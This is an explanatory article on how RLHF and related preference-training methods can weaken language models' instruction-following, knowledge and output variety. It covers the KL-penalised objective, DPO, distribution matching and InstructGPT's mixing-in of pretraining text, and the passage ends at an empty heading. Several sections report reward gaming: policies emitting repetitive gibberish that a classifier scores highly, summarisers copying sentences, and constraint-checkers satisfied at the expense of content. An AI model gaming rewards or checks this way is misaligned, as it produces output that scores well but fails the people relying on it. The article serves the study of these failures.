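# How RLHF with a learned reward model can weaken a language model's controllability, knowledge and variety, and what has been done about it

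## How RLHF with a learned reward model works and which abilities are at stake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Human raters compare outputs, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which output they would choose. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers now use it as one of several training stages after the initial training on text. Researchers have reported that some models became worse at meeting exact constraints, recalling facts or producing varied answers after this training. These losses are easier to detect than to explain, because each training stage changes the model.

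### From predicting text to predicting preferences

A language model is first pretrained. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and developers adjust its weights to make the tokens of a very large text collection as probable as possible. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the weakness of this training an objective mismatch. Predicting internet text well is a different goal from doing what a user asked, and for many requests, such as one for a funny reply, nobody can write the user's goal as a formula.

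*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both models tested gave George W. Bush's name. Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, then went on to write about state governors, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further with RLHF and other methods, added only the dates of his two terms.

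OpenAI used the classic version of the pipeline to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts then trained GPT-3 to predict such answers token by token. For the next stage, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and each pair within a ranking counted as one comparison.

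The reward model is a copy of the SFT model whose last layer gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y. To connect these numbers with human choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training then minimises, averaged over all comparisons,

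loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

so the loss falls as the score of the chosen output rises above that of the rejected one. Only differences enter the formula, which means that a reward has no natural zero. It is also a noisy quantity. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, while the raters themselves agreed with one another in about 73% of cases.

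In the last stage, the SFT model generates answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

### The objective and its optimum

A policy (the language model in training) that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. RLHF therefore normally subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, which is usually the SFT model. Training maximises

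E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference model, and E the average over prompts and over the outputs that the policy generates for them. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when both models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model rarely produces. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. In practice the reward model scores the finished answer once, while the penalty accrues token by token.

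For a given reward this problem has an exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method:

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy, q, is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β), with Z(x) as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For one prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when π equals q, so the objective is highest there. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

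An output that has zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. For the other outputs, the odds of one against another change exponentially with the difference in their rewards. One extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds against another by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, so training can turn a slight preference into near-certainty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference model can produce.

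All of this describes a target that PPO and its successors only approximate, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states. The paper also points out that the objective keeps its form when the reward r comes from a program or an answer check (a verifiable reward) instead of a learned model.

Best-of-n sampling produces a similar distribution without training the policy. A developer draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that this also reweights the reference distribution, but by the factor n · Qⁿ⁻¹ instead of RLHF's exp(r/β). Q is the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher than the given output, so only an output's rank affects its weight. The selected output outscores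 a fresh sample from the reference model with probability n/(n+1), at a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 8, the probability is 89% and the divergence is about 1.2. The divergence formula assumes that every individual output has a very low probability, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs a case in which the formula's error is unbounded. To avoid drawing n samples for every answer, developers can also fine-tune a model on the selected outputs, which is SFT with a reward model as the filter. Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement from the simplest form of this method.

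Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the optimum and works backwards. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy, the reference model and the human comparisons:

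loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

DPO uses no separate reward model and draws no samples during training; the policy itself defines an implicit reward. If a model loses an ability under DPO, the cause cannot be that the policy exploited a separate reward model. However, the implicit reward is fitted to the same noisy comparisons and can have errors of its own.

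### Three abilities and how researchers measure them

Controlled generation means producing text that meets a stated condition, such as a length, format, topic or viewpoint. The standard test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions that a short program can check. These come from 25 types, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas or putting the whole answer in JSON. In November 2023, GPT-4 met every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. By 2025 many leading models, some as small as two billion parameters, scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had fitted their models to those 25 types. They built a replacement, IFBench, with 58 new constraints, and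 GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it at the time.

Programs can check only some constraints. For constraints of style or situation, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench, which needs another language model as judge and is therefore subject to the judge's mistakes. *LIFT* (2026) observes that the constraints in IFEval and IFBench apply to the whole answer, whereas a user may want a constraint to apply to only one part. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that conflict with habits from training, which is closer to the worry about RLHF than checking a word count. Steering tests are closer still, because researchers describe a viewpoint or a whole distribution of answers in the prompt and compare the model's responses with that target. This narrower skill is called in-context steerability.

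Knowledge is harder to isolate. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse on tests including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) and French-to-English translation. SQuAD and DROP supply the relevant passage in the prompt, so a lower score on them is only weak evidence that the model has lost stored facts. Questions without accompanying text test this more directly. A related measure is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that a model claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. A model can lose calibration while staying as accurate as before, in which case its confidence no longer helps users decide which answers to trust.

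Memorisation has two senses, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. A model has memorised a fact, such as the year of a treaty, if it can state it in any wording. It has memorised a text if it reproduces a passage from its training data word for word, which researchers test by giving it the opening and comparing its continuation with the original. A chat model may answer every question about a novel yet respond to the opening line with a comment on the book instead of continuing the passage. Less verbatim recall benefits developers worried about copyright or leaked private data.

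Variety, or output diversity, is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. Researchers usually measure it by drawing many samples for one prompt and comparing them. Korbak and colleagues list entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability), perplexity and the frequency of repetitions as signs of collapse, though perplexity and repetition also reflect a loss of fluency. Diversity within one prompt and diversity across prompts need separate scores, because a model can give different answers to different prompts and still answer any one prompt nearly the same way each time.

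### What a lower score can mean

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of other abilities that comes from training a model towards human preferences. Askell and colleagues brought the term into the study of language models, though their experiments did not use RLHF. They placed 14 exemplary conversations in front of the model's input, or trained the model to behave as if the conversations were there, and compared test results with and without this step. On Python coding tasks, the added prompt lowered small models' scores and slightly raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it slightly lowered scores at every size. Ouyang and colleagues, who describe that work as concurrent with their own, applied the term to RLHF. The idea is older, as the reading list on the EA Forum includes works from 2017 and 2020. It is also broader,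 since LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* covers developer time and extra computing power too.

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by subtraction. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as the reference model's average benchmark score minus that of the tuned model. This figure doesn't show whether training erased an ability from the weights or suppressed it, so that the ability survives but the usual prompt no longer brings it out. Kim and colleagues report that recent work offers both explanations, attributing forgetting variously to interference between weights and to failures in routing an input to the right internal representation. If a different prompt, a few worked examples or brief retraining on unrelated material restores the score, suppression is the better explanation. Failure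 to restore the score is weaker evidence of erasure, since researchers may not have tried the right prompt.

The answer format can also hide an ability the model still has. Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed Lambada scores much more than their alignment prompt did. On IFEval, a model told to end an email with a certain sentence may put that sentence in bold, and a plain text match then records a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score, computed after stripping bold marks and removing an opening or closing line such as "Sure, here it is". GPT-4 scored 2.4 points higher on this measure, and PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, scored 3.9 points higher. Chat training teaches models to add such lines and markup, so a drop of two or three points on a strictly scored test is weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. The loose score can wrongly pass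 an answer, because removing a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

### Four suspects

A real loss can have four causes, which call for different remedies.

The SFT stage comes before any reward is used. Ouyang and colleagues ran it for 16 passes over the data, even though the model began to overfit after one, because the extra passes improved the ratings. A narrow set of demonstrations can reduce variety or displace knowledge during SFT. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the policy close to the SFT model, including that model's deficits. Researchers who compare only the pretrained model with the finished one will attribute the effects of SFT to reinforcement learning. They can avoid this mistake by scoring the model after each stage. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Pyatkin and colleagues report an IFEval score of 72.8 after SFT and 81.1 after DPO,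 so preference training improved constraint-following in that pipeline.

Overwriting can happen at any stage. Training on a narrow range of text changes weights that other abilities depend on, regardless of the reward. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of data matters separately from how much a model learns about preferences. They grouped preference pairs by how strongly the reference model already favoured one of the two answers, and ran DPO on each group. Training on the group where this preference was weakest raised preference accuracy by 3.33 points and lowered general ability by 0.08 points. Training on the fourth group raised preference accuracy by the same amount but lowered general ability by 0.84 points. Both losses are small, and this is a single comparison. If overwriting is the cause, mixing the original kind of text back into training should help, even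 if the reward stays the same.

Most discussions of what goes wrong in RLHF start with errors in the reward model. Chaudhari and colleagues trace these errors to limited feedback: a network fitted to relatively few comparisons assigns wrong scores to outputs unlike those it has seen, and training the policy to maximise reward pushes it towards such outputs. Past some point the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. The KL penalty is the usual defence, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that it fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs have hugely inflated scores. The policy can then collect a large reward from rare outputs while its average divergence stays small. The penalty may also miss shifts in behaviour in practice, since Gui and colleagues found large changes in answer length that the measured KL did not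 reflect.

One way to test whether the learned reward model is responsible is to replace it with a reward that makes no such errors. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the DPO version of Tülu 3 using GRPO, a relative of PPO, with rewards from a program that checks constraints instead of a learned reward model. IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. But AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The program checked the constraints accurately but measured nothing else about the answers. When told to write a tiramisu recipe without using any word twice, for example, models trained this way tend to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest countering this by adding back a preference reward from a learned reward model.

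Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward alone destroys variety even when the reward is perfect. If one output scores highest, the optimal policy produces that output every time, and better exploration or a better reward model would not change this. They argue that the KL penalty prevents this collapse by making the model match a whole distribution instead of searching for a single best output. This depends on the penalty's weight, β, which developers sometimes set to zero, as Pyatkin and colleagues did when they trained pretrained models directly. Korbak and colleagues argue that variety matters even when a user needs only one translation or summary, because the spread of a model's answers carries information about its uncertainty. They add that the single most probable output is often poor, and that methods that draw on many samples can improve on it.

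## Controlled text generation before chat models: maximising a reward or matching a distribution

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers trained small language models to write text with one required property, such as a cheerful tone or a particular word. In some of these experiments a program could check the property, so the reward had none of the errors a learned reward model makes. These experiments directly test the argument that maximising reward is enough to destroy variety. The models had between 117 and 774 million parameters and continued text instead of answering users, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to current chat models.

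### A learned reward for style

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model read a book excerpt and wrote the next 24 tokens. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a second task, the most "vividly descriptive". About 5,000 such choices were enough to train a reward model. The language model was then trained with PPO to maximise the predicted reward, with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the sentiment task and 86% in the descriptiveness task.

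The penalty limited drift and also helped define the task. Labellers judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

A more controlled test used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. Without the penalty, the policy continued three different openings with the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its probability, made the text slightly more varied, but it was still gibberish.

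The penalty could keep a model's text fluent, but it couldn't correct a faulty reward. A bug once reversed the reward while training still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues saw a subtler failure when they trained GPT-2 to summarise, again with a learned reward and a penalty. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred these copies to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases respectively, perhaps because checking for copying is a quick way to check accuracy.

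The collapse into gibberish is harder to interpret. The classifier's errors might explain it, since the classifier was trained on real reviews and plainly misjudged strings unlike any review. But the collapse might also have happened with a reward that made no mistakes.

### A target instead of a maximum

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, changed the goal of training. They look for the distribution of texts that meets the requirement and otherwise differs as little as possible, in KL divergence, from that of the original model. If every text must have some property, the answer is

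p(x) = π₀(x) · b(x) / Z

where π₀ is the original model, b(x) is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the rest, and Z is the share of the original model's texts that already have it. In other words, the target keeps the acceptable texts in their old proportions and drops the others.

A requirement can also concern the share of outputs that have some property. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model that always writes about sports and mentions a female character half the time. A reward for individual texts can't express the second requirement directly, because it applies to the outputs as a group. The same is true when a model should reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. The target distribution is then π₀(x) · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …), rescaled to sum to one, where each φ marks a property. An algorithm draws texts from the original model and adjusts the λ weights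 until the reweighted sample has the desired shares.

### Four sentences

Suppose a model can write only four different sentences, and the one it writes must contain the word "amazing". The reward is 1 if the sentence contains the word and 0 otherwise.

| Sentence | Original model | Reward alone | KL-penalised RL, β = 0.5 | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was amazing. | 15% | any share | 49% | 75% |
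| She gave an amazing speech. | 5% | the remainder | 16% | 25% |
| The train was late. | 50% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| He closed the door. | 30% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

If the model is trained only to maximise reward, every split of probability between the first two sentences earns the maximum, including one in which the model always generates text about soup. Nothing in the objective preserves the original ratio of three to one.

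KL-penalised RL multiplies the original probability of each acceptable sentence by exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 here, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The three-to-one ratio stays the same, but 35% of the outputs still lack the word. At β = 0.1, that share falls to about 0.02%, and the result is almost the same as the target of distribution matching.

The example could include a fifth string, "amazing amazing amazing", which the original model writes once in a million times. It would also earn a reward of 1, so a policy trained on reward alone might write it every time. Distribution matching would raise its probability only to five in a million.

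Khalifa and colleagues have an unnormalised formula for their target distribution, so computing it for a given text is easier than sampling texts from it. They therefore train a policy π to match the target, using an algorithm called distributional policy gradients. In its simplest form, the policy generates a text x, and training makes that text more likely in proportion to π₀(x) · b(x) / π(x). Suppose the policy has drifted to 90% soup and 10% speech. The weight is then 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, for the soup sentence and 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, for the speech sentence. Each speech sample therefore counts three times as much, which moves the policy back towards the target. At 75% soup and 25% speech, both weights equal 0.2 and the updates balance on average. An ordinary reward would be 1 for both sentences regardless of how often the policy produced each.

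### Two directions of the same divergence

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that KL-penalised RL is a kind of distribution matching. (This is a different paper from the one on Bayesian inference by Korbak, Perez and Buckley.) The target is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the original distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), which Ziegler and colleagues stated in 2019 without deriving it.

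A developer who uses KL-penalised RL sets the target only indirectly, through the reward and β. In the example, getting "amazing" in half of the outputs would require a β of about 0.72, a number that depends on how often the original model used the word. Khalifa and colleagues' procedure finds the corresponding weight from samples. The two methods can therefore have the same optimum for a single yes-or-no property, but Khalifa and colleagues' method lets the developer specify the desired share directly.

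They also measure the distance to the target in opposite directions, which matters when training stops short of the optimum. Distribution matching minimises KL(target ‖ π). With a target of 75% and 25%, a policy that writes only the soup sentence has an infinite divergence, because it gives no probability to the other 25%. RL minimises KL(π ‖ target), which is only 0.29 for the same policy. In distribution matching's direction, a policy that keeps the three-to-one ratio but writes about trains and doors half the time has a divergence of only 0.69. One would therefore expect unfinished RL to lose variety and unfinished distribution matching to produce some outputs that don't meet the requirement.

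### What happened to GPT-2

Korbak and colleagues compared the methods on ten tasks with the smallest GPT-2, which wrote texts of 40 tokens. Six tasks required every text to have a certain property. In four of these, a fixed rule checked for "amazing", for "WikiLeaks", for at least one word from a list about science, or for at least one word from a list about politics, depending on the task. In the other two, a pre-trained classifier judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. None of the six used a reward model trained on human preferences.

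The first method was REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, which maximised the reward with no penalty. The second was PPO with a KL penalty, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work. The third was distribution matching with a refinement by Korbak and colleagues. The table gives the share of texts that met the requirement and then the KL divergence from GPT-2.

| Requirement | GPT-2 | REINFORCE | PPO with KL penalty | Distribution matching |
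|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0% | 100%; 78.4 | 82%; 5.9 | 69%; 4.7 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 0% | 100%; 117.2 | 68%; 6.0 | 77%; 7.5 |
| Science word | 6% | 100%; 66.7 | 100%; 5.9 | 54%; 2.1 |
| Politics word | 7% | 100%; 65.1 | 100%; 5.9 | 49%; 1.4 |
| Positive sentiment | 17% | 100%; 80.1 | 98%; 6.0 | 60%; 1.9 |
| Negative sentiment | 13% | 100%; 70.4 | 95%; 6.0 | 51%; 1.6 |

Models trained with REINFORCE met every requirement, but their text was repetitive or incoherent. The model for the science list wrote "data of data of data", and the one for positive sentiment repeated the word "charm" to the end of the text. Samples for "WikiLeaks" mentioned the name and then alternated "committee" and "chair"; one such text appeared 570 times, word for word, among 10,000 samples. Distinct-1, a score that falls when a text repeats its own words, dropped from 0.86 to 0.29 on the science task and 0.26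 on the politics task. Text with a high Distinct-1 score can still be incoherent, however. For negative sentiment, the score stayed at 0.83 while the model wrote ungrammatical strings of insults.

REINFORCE moved much further from GPT-2 than the science requirement made necessary. GPT-2 already met the requirement in 6% of its texts, and a model that wrote only those texts, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence from GPT-2 of log(1/0.06), or about 2.8. REINFORCE ended at 66.7. A fixed rule supplied the reward, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the difference. The rule checked exactly for science words but did not check whether the text made sense, and the objective had no other term to preserve qualities the rule left out. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, describe a similar pattern with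 BLEU and ROUGE, automatic scores based on short word sequences in translations and summaries. Training on these scores often made the text worse as the scores rose.

PPO with a penalty kept the text readable, but variety still fell. Korbak and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU-5, which rises as different samples share more phrases. Across the six tasks, GPT-2 scored 0.80 to 0.82, PPO 0.88 to 0.92, and REINFORCE 0.93 to 0.97. In the positive sentiment task, 992 of PPO's 10,000 samples were the same newspaper subscription notice, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. The notice is fluent and GPT-2 could plausibly have written it, so a check for gibberish or for repeated words within a text would not catch the problem.

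Distribution matching scored between 0.86 and 0.91, but its advantage over PPO is less clear than the averages suggest. In four tasks it met the requirement only about half the time, as expected from the direction of its divergence, and a model that changes less naturally stays more varied. It met the requirement more often than PPO only on "WikiLeaks", where its text was slightly less varied, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.91 against 0.90. PPO's drift figures also partly reflect the experimenters' decision to adjust the penalty during training to aim for a divergence of 6. That was more than double what the science task needed and too little for "WikiLeaks", where meeting the requirement every time takes at least 8.5. A comparison at equal success rates would have been fairer.

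The difference between REINFORCE and the other two methods is far too large for such objections to matter. Korbak and colleagues call the damage catastrophic forgetting, but they measured what the models wrote and did not test whether lost abilities could be recovered.

In four further tasks, the goal was for a given proportion of texts to have some feature, such as half of a set of short biographies being about women. PPO and REINFORCE were not tested on these tasks because their rewards apply to one text at a time. On the biography task, distribution matching raised the score from 0.19 to 0.81, where 1 is best, with a KL divergence of only 0.66 from the original model.

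### Costs and later use

Khalifa and colleagues point out that if developers could draw texts directly from the target distribution, matching it would amount to ordinary supervised training on those texts. Since developers can't do this, the algorithm has to find acceptable texts by sampling. GPT-2 writes "WikiLeaks" in fewer than one text in a thousand, so at the start most batches of 512 texts contain no useful example. To reduce this problem, Khalifa and colleagues draw samples from a separate model, which they replace with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to the target. Training is still noisy because a rare text with a large weight can strongly affect an update.

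Korbak and colleagues' refinement reduces the noise by subtracting a baseline from the weights, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. In the simplest case the baseline is Z, which was 0.2 in the four-sentence example, and the corrected weights are zero once the policy matches the target. With batches of 256 texts, the refined method needed a million samples to get "amazing" into half of its outputs, a level the version without a baseline never reached. The baseline improved success in seven of the ten tasks and kept the model closer to the original in all ten. Every training run took about five days on two Nvidia V100 processors, for a model of 117 million parameters and texts of 40 tokens. Models that answer prompts are harder to train this way because every prompt has its own target and its own Z.

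Korbak and colleagues suggested borrowing more from reinforcement learning, including learned estimates of future reward and limits on the size of each update. Developers of chat models mostly used PPO and later DPO instead. DPO starts from the same formula for the target distribution but uses a different algorithm to reach it.

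## InstructGPT: lower benchmark scores and the mixing-in of pretraining text

The GPT-2 experiments measured how reinforcement learning changed a model's writing, but not its other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues tested those in 2022 when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which became the best-known example of an alignment tax. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters using PPO with a KL penalty. A single learned reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the outputs of all three.

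### Preferred answers, lower scores

On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answer to the largest GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 also received a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

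However, scores on several public benchmarks fell. The table gives the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt. "PPO" is ordinary RLHF, and "PPO-ptx" is the remedy OpenAI adopted for InstructGPT.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD v2, without | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
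| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, without | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, without | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

When the prompt included worked examples, PPO lowered the largest model's scores by about 18 points on SQuAD, 13 on translation, 7 on DROP and 3 on HellaSwag. The smaller models' scores fell less on all four.

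The scoring could explain part of why the model scored worse on reading comprehension while inventing less when it worked from a text. SQuAD and DROP use F1, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44", the answer contains all three reference words but adds two more, so its F1 by a simple word count is 75 out of 100. A model trained to please labellers may well write fuller answers like this. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how much of the drop came from this.

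Other results fit the same explanation. The score fell least on HellaSwag, where the model writes nothing and the evaluation picks the continuation it gives the highest probability. With examples in the prompt, the largest model scored 94% at labelling film reviews as positive or negative both before and after PPO. Its score rose from 61% to 71% on RTE, a yes-or-no test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage. But it fell from 80% to 65% on a test in which the model has to write out the noun that a pronoun refers to. That test has only 104 questions, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

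The worked examples also help distinguish suppressed abilities from lost ones. On DROP without examples, the SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3. With four example passages in the prompt, it scored slightly above GPT-3, so supervised training had not erased the ability. For the PPO model, the examples roughly halved the gap on DROP but only narrowed the translation gap from 14.8 points to 13.3. Either some of the translation ability was lost or the examples were not enough to bring it out.

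The difference between the SFT and PPO columns may not come from reinforcement learning alone, because the PPO models started from different SFT models, whose scores are not in the published benchmark table. Those models were trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen, and their training data included 10% pretraining text because this helped the later PPO stage.

The lower scores may not matter much to users. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public benchmark tasks with instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Even so, OpenAI wanted to eliminate the drop in scores, because developers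 who need the lost abilities would have a reason to use the unaligned model.

### Training on the reward and on web text together

The remedy was rehearsal, which means continuing to train on old material so that the model doesn't forget it. PPO-ptx adds a third term to the RLHF objective and maximises

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ · E[log π(z)]

The first expectation is the usual RLHF objective. In the second, z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(z) is the log probability that the policy assigns to it. The weight γ was 27.8, and β was 0.02. Training used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy generated, or about two million in all.

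At each step, the algorithm computes a PPO gradient and a pretraining gradient, multiplies the second by γ and adds them together. The pretraining gradient is the same kind of update that produced GPT-3. If PPO changes a weight in a way that makes ordinary French sentences less probable, the pretraining gradient pushes that weight back. It doesn't counteract changes that leave the pretraining text as probable as before. The model can therefore learn a new way of answering, provided that it still predicts web text well.

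With worked examples in the prompt, the largest PPO-ptx model matched GPT-3 on SQuAD, beat it on HellaSwag, and recovered about three quarters of the points lost on translation and DROP. Without examples, it stayed more than four points below GPT-3 on both SQuAD and translation, and its DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with GPT-3's 27.5. The 6-billion-parameter model scored lower on DROP with PPO-ptx (10.6) than with plain PPO (12.3). The scores with examples show that the ability to do DROP had largely survived, so mixing in pretraining text seems to have done little to change how the model responds to questions without examples.

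Mixing in pretraining text hardly changed labellers' preferences. The larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

Mixing in pretraining text did clearer harm to truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. By an automatic measure, the smallest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 19% of the time. PPO raised this to 52%, but PPO-ptx reached only 29%. For the largest models the figures were 25%, 75% and 69%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic measure overstated the gains from PPO, but human raters also judged the smallest PPO-ptx model slightly worse than GPT-3. The pretraining text probably did this harm because web text contains the same misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing it in can bring back unwanted behaviour present in the pretraining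 data, and suggest filtering that data for toxic content.

Mixing in pretraining text also doubled the training time. With four passages per answer instead of eight, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. Using 32 improved human ratings in early experiments, but training took several times as long. In total, the largest PPO-ptx model still needed less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

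### Why a stronger KL penalty was no substitute

Increasing the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from changing, worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues tested larger penalties on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with γ set to zero and the original GPT-3 as the reference model. They raised the penalty's coefficient, β, as far as 2.0, 100 times the normal value, but scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward on validation prompts fell considerably. When they varied γ instead, values of 20 or more reversed the losses on both benchmarks with only a small reduction in reward.

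The KL penalty and the pretraining term measure change on different texts. The penalty is computed only on answers that the policy generates for customers' prompts, more than 96% of which were in English. If PPO made every French sentence a thousand times less probable, and no prompt called for French, the policy's answers would not change and neither would the penalty. But the pretraining term would fall by γ log 1000, or about 6.9γ, for every French sentence in the pretraining sample.

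The two terms also measure KL divergence in opposite directions. Maximising E[log π(z)] is equivalent to minimising KL(pretraining data ‖ π), the direction used in distribution matching, which heavily penalises π for dropping any kind of text in that data. The KL penalty puts π first instead. A strong KL penalty limits changes to the answers to customers' prompts, which RLHF is supposed to change, and protects other abilities only to the extent that they depend on the same weights.

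This comparison used only the smallest model, and Ouyang and colleagues chose γ by looking at DROP and SQuAD, so the recovery on those two benchmarks is less surprising. The same γ also helped on HellaSwag and translation, which is better evidence that mixing in pretraining text works. But it did not stop the decline permanently. When they trained the smallest model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

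The KL penalty was still necessary when pretraining text was mixed in. Human ratings were best with the penalty's coefficient β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and were poor at both 0 and 2.

### A tax on small models only?

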